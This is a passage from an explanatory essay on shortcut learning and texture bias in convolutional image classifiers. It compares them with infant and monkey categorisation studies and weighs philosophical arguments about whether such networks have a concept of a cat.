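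Shah and colleagues also joined each photograph of a car to a handwritten 0 and each photograph of a truck to a handwritten 1. ResNet-50 and three other CNNs learned to use only the digits, although GoogLeNet could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

What this implies for fur is less clear, because nobody can count the divisions needed to recognise a tabby's coat or outline. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier studies used partly artificial data because "feature" had no rigorous general definition. They define the term rigorously, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

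Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested how well a simple classifier could recover shape, texture and colour from an untrained network with random weights. Their pictures combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Colour was the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture.

When AlexNet and ResNet-50 were trained on pictures in which two cues always agreed, they favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as before training. Sometimes the less favoured cue became harder to recover than it had been in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

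This result counts against the idea that CNNs prefer texture because it is always simpler. Kayyam's networks favoured stripes and dots over squares and circles, so the preference depends on how the pictures present each cue. Both experiments also used clean shapes, without the bending legs and fur-blurred edges of a photographed cat.

### Reliable cues and available cues

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the category, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it. The researchers gave each artificial example a "core" number that indicated the correct category 90% of the time and a "shortcut" number that did so less often.

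In one setting, the shortcut was right 85% of the time. If the two categories are cats and dogs, the core number averages +1.28 for cats and −1.28 for dogs, while the shortcut averages +1.04 and −1.04, each with a standard deviation of 1. The two numbers have a correlation of 0.6 within each category, so the information they provide partly overlaps. The best classifier for these values gives the core number about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut.

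The researchers then made the shortcut 64 times larger before passing it to the network. This adds no information, because a classifier can compensate by making the weight 64 times smaller. Even so, networks with hidden layers relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier would, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. The larger corrections that a larger input produces during training can't fully explain the bias, because they also occur in linear networks, which showed little of it. In the paper's mathematical analysis, the bias also appears in networks that replace negative values with zero, as CNNs do, but not in linear ones. The analysis relies on approximations and covers only very wide networks with two layers.

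Size had a similar effect in pictures. ResNet-18 learned to classify pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the category. When the circle's area was four times the square's, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even if it was less reliable than the square's.

Fur usually covers more of a photograph than the edge of the animal does, and the background often covers even more. In a 2022 study by Tartaglini and co-authors, models gave more shape answers as the researchers faded the background texture. Availability and the training data can therefore both favour fur, because its large area makes it easy to extract and random cropping makes the outline less reliable. A network can learn large letters as easily as small ones and still favour fur after training on cropped photographs.

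A shortcut's availability is hard to measure separately from its correlation with the correct label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a measure of availability rose when this correlation was stronger. The measure also failed when several shortcuts competed, because it could not detect a shortcut that the network learned later than another.

### A shortcut of one pixel

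Even a very small cue can displace everything else. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in each CIFAR-10 training photograph, using the same position and colour for every picture in a category. For each category, a program searched 8,192 combinations of position and colour for the one that would differ most, and most consistently, from the original pictures.

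After training on these photographs, ResNet-18 classified only 15.6% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 94.0% after normal training. Random guessing would give 10%. Two small vision transformers fell from 87–89% to about 18%, so the problem is not specific to convolution.

The animals were still easy to recognise, since a network trained on the original photographs classified 99.5% of the altered ones correctly. When Wu and colleagues applied the pixel changes to photographs from other categories, the network trained with the shortcut gave the label that went with the pixel change 72.4% of the time.

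One pixel is about a thousandth of a CIFAR-10 picture, so availability depends on more than area. This pixel was also perfectly reliable, which is rare in unaltered photographs. The experiment is best understood as an extreme case of what happened with the copyright tag on the horse pictures, and it shows that a CNN's bias is not towards texture as such.

### Whether a preference for shape makes networks robust

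Rain, noise and poor lighting often damage texture more than outlines, so a network that uses shape might make fewer mistakes in these conditions. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by comparing four ways of training ResNet-50. The third column shows how well each network helps locate objects in photographs, and the fourth shows its errors on images with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and fog.

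| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score | Error on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Repainted only | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Training on both kinds of picture clearly helped. But the network trained only on repainted pictures, which had a shape bias of 81%, did slightly worse than the ordinary network on damaged pictures overall. It did better on noisy images and worse on blurred and compressed ones. Part of its error comes from its lower accuracy on undamaged photographs, so the comparison slightly understates its robustness. Still, if shape bias were the main cause of robustness, this network should have had an advantage. The networks trained on both collections also had twice as many pictures to learn from, and more varied ones, which may help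 explain their robustness.

*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) suggests that repainting, a form of data augmentation, may instead produce the robustness by adding variety to the training pictures, and that the higher shape bias may be a mostly unrelated by-product. The researchers also trained networks on edge maps, which keep the contours and discard the surface. Only training with painting styles considerably improved results on damaged pictures. If a preference for shape were enough, edge maps should have helped too.

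The developmental schedule leaves the same question open. Networks that Lu and colleagues trained with it were about twice as accurate as ordinary ones on the pictures most heavily damaged by noise, blur or bad weather. They scored 39% under one strong adversarial attack, compared with 11% for ordinary networks. The gradual improvement in contrast contributed most to both shape bias and robustness, but it may have produced the two separately by removing weak detail from the early training pictures.

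Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. They measured shape bias and how much each network depended on coarse or fine detail. None of these measures was enough to predict how well a network would generalise across the full range of tests. Shape bias may still matter for particular tests, such as drawings, which have little texture. For photographs taken in fog or with a noisy camera, testing the network directly on such images is a better guide than its shape-bias score.

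## Whether accurate sorting shows a grasp of the category

Even a network that sorted pictures correctly in fog and in drawings might not have learned what a cat is. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. The network sorts pictures only by surface cues, such as fur, short contours and backgrounds.
2. Those cues can come apart from being a cat. A toy can have realistic fur, and some cats have no fur at all.
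3. Anything that sorts only by cues that can come apart from being a cat has no concept of a cat.
4. Therefore, the network has no concept of a cat.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, but the first one is ambiguous. If "surface cues" means texture and background, the premise is too strong, because ResNet-50 also depends on local shape and InceptionV1 has a circuit that assembles a dog's head from its parts. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) reports that networks trained on ordinary photographs become sensitive to very small differences in shape. The networks also responded to "non-accidental" properties, such as whether an edge is straight or curved, which usually stay the same when the viewpoint changes. But a network that is sensitive to shape can still classify an image by its texture,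 as happened with the elephant-skin cat.

If "surface cues" means anything visible, the premise is true of every image classifier and of a person who has only a photograph to go by.

The second premise holds for every visible cue, including the ones people use. A bronze statue can have the outline of a cat and all its parts in the right places without being a cat. The sceptic's argument would therefore apply as much to a network that relied on global shape as to one that relied on fur, so evidence of texture bias cannot show whether a network grasps the category. The argument depends mostly on the third premise.

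People can draw on more than visible cues. Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz (1993), in *Evidence for representations of perceptually similar natural categories*, distinguish perceptual categories, which are based on surface features, from adults' conceptual categories. Adults can use their concept of a dog to infer things that no picture shows and to explain why all dogs are one kind of animal. Quinn and colleagues presume that young infants know little about dogs beyond how they look, which makes infants a good test of the third premise.

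### Infants

Infants of three or four months cannot name anything, but they tend to look longer at what is new to them. Quinn and colleagues showed each infant 12 photographs of cats or 12 of dogs, two at a time. They then put a new cat beside a new dog and measured how long the infant looked at each:

novelty preference = time spent on the animal from the new category / time spent on both animals

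If an infant who has seen only cats looks at the new dog for 13 seconds and at the new cat for 7, the preference for the dog is 65%. A score of 50% means no preference.

The 12 infants who had seen cats averaged 65.1%. They apparently grouped the new cat with the cats they had seen, but not the dog. The 12 who had seen dogs averaged 50.2%, so their category of dogs seemed to include cats. Other infants showed no general preference for either animal and could tell individual cats and individual dogs apart, which rules out two simpler explanations.

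The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, because the scores of the infants who had seen dogs varied so much. Quinn and colleagues suspected that the dogs they had shown were too varied to form a clear category. When they used a less varied selection, two more groups of infants did prefer the new cat, with averages of 63.4% and 65.1%.

French, Mareschal and colleagues (2004), in *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization*, offered a more exact explanation. They took ten measurements of each animal, including leg length, head width and the distance between the eyes. In the original photographs, most of the cats' measurements fell within the dogs' range, but most of the dogs' fell outside the cats' range. If the cats' noses were 2 to 3 units long and the dogs' 1 to 6, for example, a new cat with a nose of 2.5 would fit in with the dogs an infant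 had seen, but a new dog with a nose of 5 would not fit in with the cats.

To test this idea, French and colleagues used a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. It passed the ten measurements through only eight units, so it had to learn which combinations of values were typical. They treated its error on a new animal as the equivalent of an infant's looking time, since both should be larger for something unfamiliar.

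They then put together two new sets of photographs, slightly altering some of the animals. In the first set, the cats varied widely and the dogs resembled one another, so that the dogs now fell within the cats' range. In the second, the two ranges barely overlapped. The autoencoder predicted that the asymmetry would reverse with the first set and disappear with the second, and new groups of infants behaved as predicted.

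| Photographs | Preference for the new dog after seeing cats | Preference for the new cat after seeing dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Original set, cats within the dogs' range | 65.1% | 50.2% |
| New set, dogs within the cats' range | 56.1% | 72.7% |
| New set, little overlap | 61.3% | 63.0% |

In the set with little overlap, the dogs were still more varied than the cats, yet infants separated the animals in both directions, so overlap explains the results better than variety does. Ten adults sorted both new sets into cats and dogs almost perfectly, so the pictures changed the infants' categories without making the animals ambiguous to people who already knew cats and dogs.

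Each figure comes from only 12 infants, and a score of 56.1% does not prove that a group had no preference. But the reversal was predicted in advance, and the two groups in that experiment differed significantly. The autoencoder also worked from measurements rather than pixels. Its success shows that surface measurements are enough to account for what the infants did, but it does not show that infants use these ten measurements.

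Quinn and Eimas (1996), in *Perceptual Cues That Permit Categorical Differentiation of Animal Species by Infants*, found that infants needed to see the face and head, and nothing else, to form a category of cats that excluded dogs. Parkhi and colleagues' face model also separated cats from dogs better than their fur model did. *Perceptual categorization of cat and dog silhouettes by 3- to 4-month-old infants* (2001) reports that infants can tell the two apart from silhouettes, so they do not depend on the coat.

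However, their category differs slightly from the adult one. In *Development of Exclusivity in Perceptually Based Categories of Young Infants* (Eimas, Quinn and Cowan, 1994), infants who had seen cats excluded dogs from the category but accepted lionesses. They excluded both dogs and lionesses only after a different kind of familiarisation.

If the infants in these studies had no concept of a cat, then accurate sorting is weak evidence of a concept in any learner, living or artificial. If they had a simple concept, the sceptic's third premise is false, because the infants formed that concept from surface cues. French and colleagues think that children build their later concepts by adding less obvious information to these early perceptual categories, which would make sorting by appearance a first step towards understanding. They note that other psychologists disagree about how this change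 happens.

Infants still have advantages over a CNN. The infants formed their categories without labels, from 12 pictures and 90 seconds of viewing, far less than a network gets from ImageNet. A child also goes on to touch cats, hear about them and watch them move. A classifier trained only on photographs and labels has no comparable way to add to what it has learned about them.

### Monkeys and a movable boundary

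Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues (2001), in *Categorical representation of visual stimuli in the primate prefrontal cortex*, trained two monkeys that had no experience of cats or dogs to tell them apart. They made the pictures by blending computer models of three kinds of cat and three breeds of dog in different proportions. A blend of 60% cat and 40% dog counted as a cat, and the reverse counted as a dog. All the pictures had the same colours and shading, so the monkeys had to use shape.

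Monkeys saw one picture and, after a delay, another. They had to release a lever if both belonged to the same category. They were right about 90% of the time, even with 60:40 blends of cat and dog.

The researchers also recorded from 395 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. One neuron responded more to dogs than to cats, and about as strongly to a 60% dog as to a pure one. To check for this pattern more generally, they compared pairs of pictures along the scale from cat to dog:

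category ratio = average difference in activity between categories / average difference in activity within a category

A neuron that responded only to gradual changes in appearance should have a ratio of about 1. Neurons that distinguished between pictures had an average ratio of 1.30 while the first picture was visible and 1.49 during the delay.

The researchers then retrained one monkey on three new categories, each combining one kind of cat with one breed of dog. After retraining, the monkey was right more than 85% of the time. Neurons in the same area no longer separated cats from dogs, but during the delay they separated the three new groups.

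Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, an earlier stage of visual processing, do not seem to favour category over appearance, according to *Comparison of Primate Prefrontal and Premotor Cortex Neuronal Activity Visual Categorization* (Cromer, Roy and colleagues, 2011). The monkeys may therefore have kept much the same description of the animals' appearance and changed the rule they applied to it. Engineers do something similar when they keep a CNN's early layers fixed and train a new final classifier.

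The monkeys' success is evidence of flexible visual learning, but it is no reason to think they had learned anything about cats beyond where the experimenters had put the boundary. A sharp boundary does not require a concept either. Suppose a simple classifier measures the share of cat in a blend, *x*, and scores "cat" as 40 × (x − 0.5) and "dog" always as 0. The softmax formula then assigns "cat" a probability of 98% when the blend is 60% cat and 2% when it is 40% cat.

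### Cues that people fail to learn

Infants and monkeys resemble networks in learning categories from visible regularities. Adults can be worse at it. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people and CNNs to sort invented figures into five categories. Each figure consisted of coloured patches grouped into segments. In the main experiments, two cues indicated the category. One was global shape, meaning the arrangement of the segments. The other cue differed between experiments:

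- the position of a single patch of a certain colour
- the colour of one segment
- the average size of the patches
- the colour of the whole figure.

After training, the researchers tested each learner on four kinds of new picture to find out which cue it had picked up. In some pictures the cues agreed, in some they conflicted, and in the others only one was present. When the cues conflicted, the researchers counted the answer that matched the shape as correct.

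| What the learner uses | Cues agree | Cues conflict | Shape only | Other cue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | High | High | High | Low |
| The other cue | High | Low | Low | High |
| Both | High | Medium | High | High |
| Neither | Low | Low | Low | Low |

People relied on shape and overlooked the predictive patch or segment, even when shape was missing from a fifth of the training pictures and was therefore the less reliable cue. When the other cue was the colour of the whole figure, some people learned the colour and others the shape, but they generally did not learn both.

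The CNNs relied more on the other cue than on shape, and their reliance on it increased when it became more predictive. This was true even when the researchers first trained a CNN to favour shape and then froze its convolutional layers.

In two further experiments, Malhotra and colleagues removed shape as a cue, and in one they also told people what type of cue to look for. People still failed to learn the categories from local cues, although these were clearly visible.

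Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the preference for shape has different sources in people and CNNs. People bring a strong bias to a new task, while CNNs adapt to whichever features are useful for it. The results support this description of their behavior, but they don't show where the human bias comes from. The participants were adults with decades of visual experience, and they could have learned the bias even though an hour or so of contrary evidence didn't overcome it.

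A CNN adapts easily, which can also destroy what it has learned. In one experiment in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) added a single pixel that identified the category to training photographs from only three of CIFAR-10's ten categories, much as in the one-pixel shortcut. VGG-16 classified nearly 90% of images from the seven unaltered categories correctly, so it had learned ordinary features for those. On the other three, it was nearly perfect with the pixel and worse than chance without it, possibly because it had learned to treat the absence of a pixel as evidence for the seven unaltered categories.

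In another experiment, Malhotra and Bowers first trained VGG-16 on ordinary photographs from all ten categories, then continued its training with a pixel added to the photographs in every category. Afterwards, it did little better than guessing on photographs without the pixel, including kinds it had previously classified well. People, by contrast, do not forget what cats look like when they learn an easier way to identify them. Whether a network "has" a category may therefore depend on the category and the stage of training, so a single verdict on the whole network can mislead.

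### Similar scores from different mechanisms

Some researchers compare deep neural networks, the broader class that includes CNNs, with people by measuring how well the networks predict human answers or brain activity. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, object that a network can predict these well even if its mechanisms are quite different from a person's. They borrow the example of a digital clock, which perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but works differently.

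Representational similarity analysis is a common method for comparing a network with a brain. Researchers measure how differently the brain responds to the two pictures in each pair, do the same for the network, and calculate the correlation between the two lists of differences, or distances. Suppose the distances in a brain are 1 between a cat and a dog, 5 between a cat and a car, and 5 between a dog and a car. Suppose also that a network measures only how far a planted dot is from the left edge of each picture. If the dot is at 0 for cats, 1 for dogs and 5 for cars, the network's distances are 1, 5 and 4. The correlation is 0.97, although the network uses no information about the animals or cars themselves.

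Bowers and colleagues report that Marin Dujmović and others carried out a real version of this test. They trained networks on photographs with small patches of pixels that indicated the category. When they placed the patches so that the distances between them matched distances in macaque brain activity, the networks scored as well as networks trained on ImageNet and then on the same photographs without patches. This is strong evidence that a high score can be misleading, but it does not show that other networks' high scores are misleading, because ordinary photographs rarely contain patches arranged to match brain activity.

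Bowers and colleagues also point to errors. Two observers can be equally accurate but fail on different pictures. Cohen's kappa corrects their agreement for what accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two observers are each right on 80% of pictures and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they should agree on 68%. If they agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. For pictures reduced to edges, Bowers and colleagues give a κ of only 0.17 between people and the ten networks then ranked highest on Brain-Score. Models trained on much larger collections of pictures, such as CLIP, agreed more closely with people, but a substantial gap remained.

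They conclude that researchers should test networks with controlled experiments, which change one property of a picture at a time. Psychologists and computer scientists published replies to the article, and Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues answered them in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*. Several critics had taken the article as a call to abandon DNNs, but Bowers and colleagues say they want researchers to keep improving them while also pursuing other kinds of model.

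A more substantial disagreement concerned models that cannot process photographs. Some critics think any model of vision must at least be able to process them. Bowers and colleagues reply that a model that works on simple line drawings can explain something about human vision that a photograph classifier does not, such as people's sensitivity to how parts fit together. Felix Wichmann and co-authors argue that science needs both prediction and explanation. The two sides are closer than they may seem, because controlled experiments also test predictions.

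Bradley Love and Robert Mok cited an experiment that replaced a DNN's own values with brain activity. The DNN still recognised objects more often than chance, and they took this as evidence that the two have similar representations. Bowers and colleagues answer that its accuracy fell from about 80% to below 10% in one test and from about 58% to below 2% in another. They add that a mapping between brain and network could link shape in one to texture in the other. Their objection is reasonable, but it also means this kind of experiment cannot show that the representations differ.

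Walter Veit and Heather Browning pointed out that different mechanisms can give rise to the same ability, as bird and bat wings both allow flight. A network that works differently from human vision is a poor model of it, but the network could still have a concept of a cat.

### When failure is weak evidence

Test results can also make a network seem to know less than it does. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied a distinction from linguistics to comparisons between people and machines. *Competence* is what a system knows, and *performance* is what it does on a particular test. Someone who loses track of a very long sentence may still know its grammar. Firestone argued that a network's failure may likewise reflect a limit on its performance rather than its competence, and that fair comparisons should put people and machines under similar constraints.

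French and colleagues make the same allowance for infants, who may have a category but fail to retrieve it in a looking task. The allowance applies to adults too. The people in the *Feature blindness* experiments could surely see where a coloured patch was, so their failure to sort by its position doesn't mean they had no concept of position.

For networks, the distinction is most useful when researchers can identify the limit and remove it. Hermann and colleagues came close to this when they recovered an object's shape from a layer of ResNet-50, although the network's output usually did not match that shape.

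Without such a test, one could excuse any failure by appealing to hidden competence. That excuse is weak for the network that lost its ability to sort the categories after training with the telltale pixel. The test pictures were ordinary photographs in a normal format, and the network had classified such pictures well before that training. A hidden layer might still have held useful information, but the network could no longer use it to answer.

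### Abstraction and unfamiliar knowledge

The philosopher Cameron Buckner challenged the sceptic more directly in 2018, arguing that CNNs carry out a real form of abstraction. Philosophers have long asked how people get from particular triangles, each with its own angles and sides, to a general idea that covers them all. Buckner's answer is that a series of transformations makes the description of an object less and less sensitive to irrelevant differences, such as its position or pose. A CNN does this by alternating filters with pooling.

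If Buckner is right, "surface cue" is a poor description of what the later layers detect. A unit that responds to a dog's head facing either way detects something that many different arrangements of pixels share. But a network can also abstract away too much. In the visual anagrams, ResNet-50 often disregarded how an animal's parts were arranged.

In 2020, Buckner considered features that people cannot use, such as the faint patterns in the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. He argued that such patterns may give networks genuine knowledge that people lack, or they may be artefacts of how networks process pictures. The fact that people miss them does not show which they are. A faint pattern caused by the structure of cat fur would be worth knowing about, whereas one caused by the way a website compresses its cat pictures would predict the label just as well only for pictures from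 that website.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives more weight to abilities that accuracy doesn't measure. She associates understanding with concepts that connect to other knowledge and let people predict, explain and draw analogies. In a 2019 book, she describes a network that one of her students trained to detect animals in photographs. It had learned to answer "animal" when the background was blurred, because photographers usually focus on the animal. The blur was a good cue, but it offered no way to form concepts of that kind. Mitchell does not insist that all understanding must be human, though. In a 2023 article on language models, she and David Krakauer suggested that AI may have produced new kinds of understanding.

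Buckner and Mitchell are partly answering different questions. Buckner asks how a system gets from particular pictures to a general category, while Mitchell asks what the system can do once it has that category, so a CNN could meet his standard without meeting hers.

### Three separate questions

The sceptic's conclusion that a network "has no concept of a cat" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

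Whether a network has a concept of a cat depends partly on what counts as a concept. If it is enough to group varied pictures of cats together and exclude dogs, many networks have one, and so do three-month-old infants. The relevant evidence then comes from tests with new poses and settings, and from studies of what the later layers respond to. If a concept must also support inferences, such as that a cat was once a kitten, sorting tests are the wrong kind of evidence. An ordinary ImageNet classifier produces only category scores, so it cannot express such an inference. This limitation has little to do with its texture bias, because a classifier that relied entirely on shape would share it.

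Differences in cues and errors matter a great deal in judging whether a network has the human concept of a cat or dog. The conflict experiments, the low agreement on edge pictures and the *Feature blindness* results are all evidence against a close match between standard CNNs and people. High scores for predicting brain activity are weaker evidence, unless controlled experiments rule out other explanations. Even a match in visual cues would cover only part of the human concept, since adults also know things about cats that they can't see.

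Tests under the expected changes are the best evidence of whether a classifier's accuracy will hold when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues describe nested sets of decision rules, in which a rule belongs in the smallest set because it keeps working, whether or not people would use it. A stable trace of cat fur that no person could see might serve a classifier well in every country and with every camera. Human-like cues don't guarantee accuracy. A network that judged outlines exactly as people do would do well on silhouettes, but it could still count a bronze statue as a cat.
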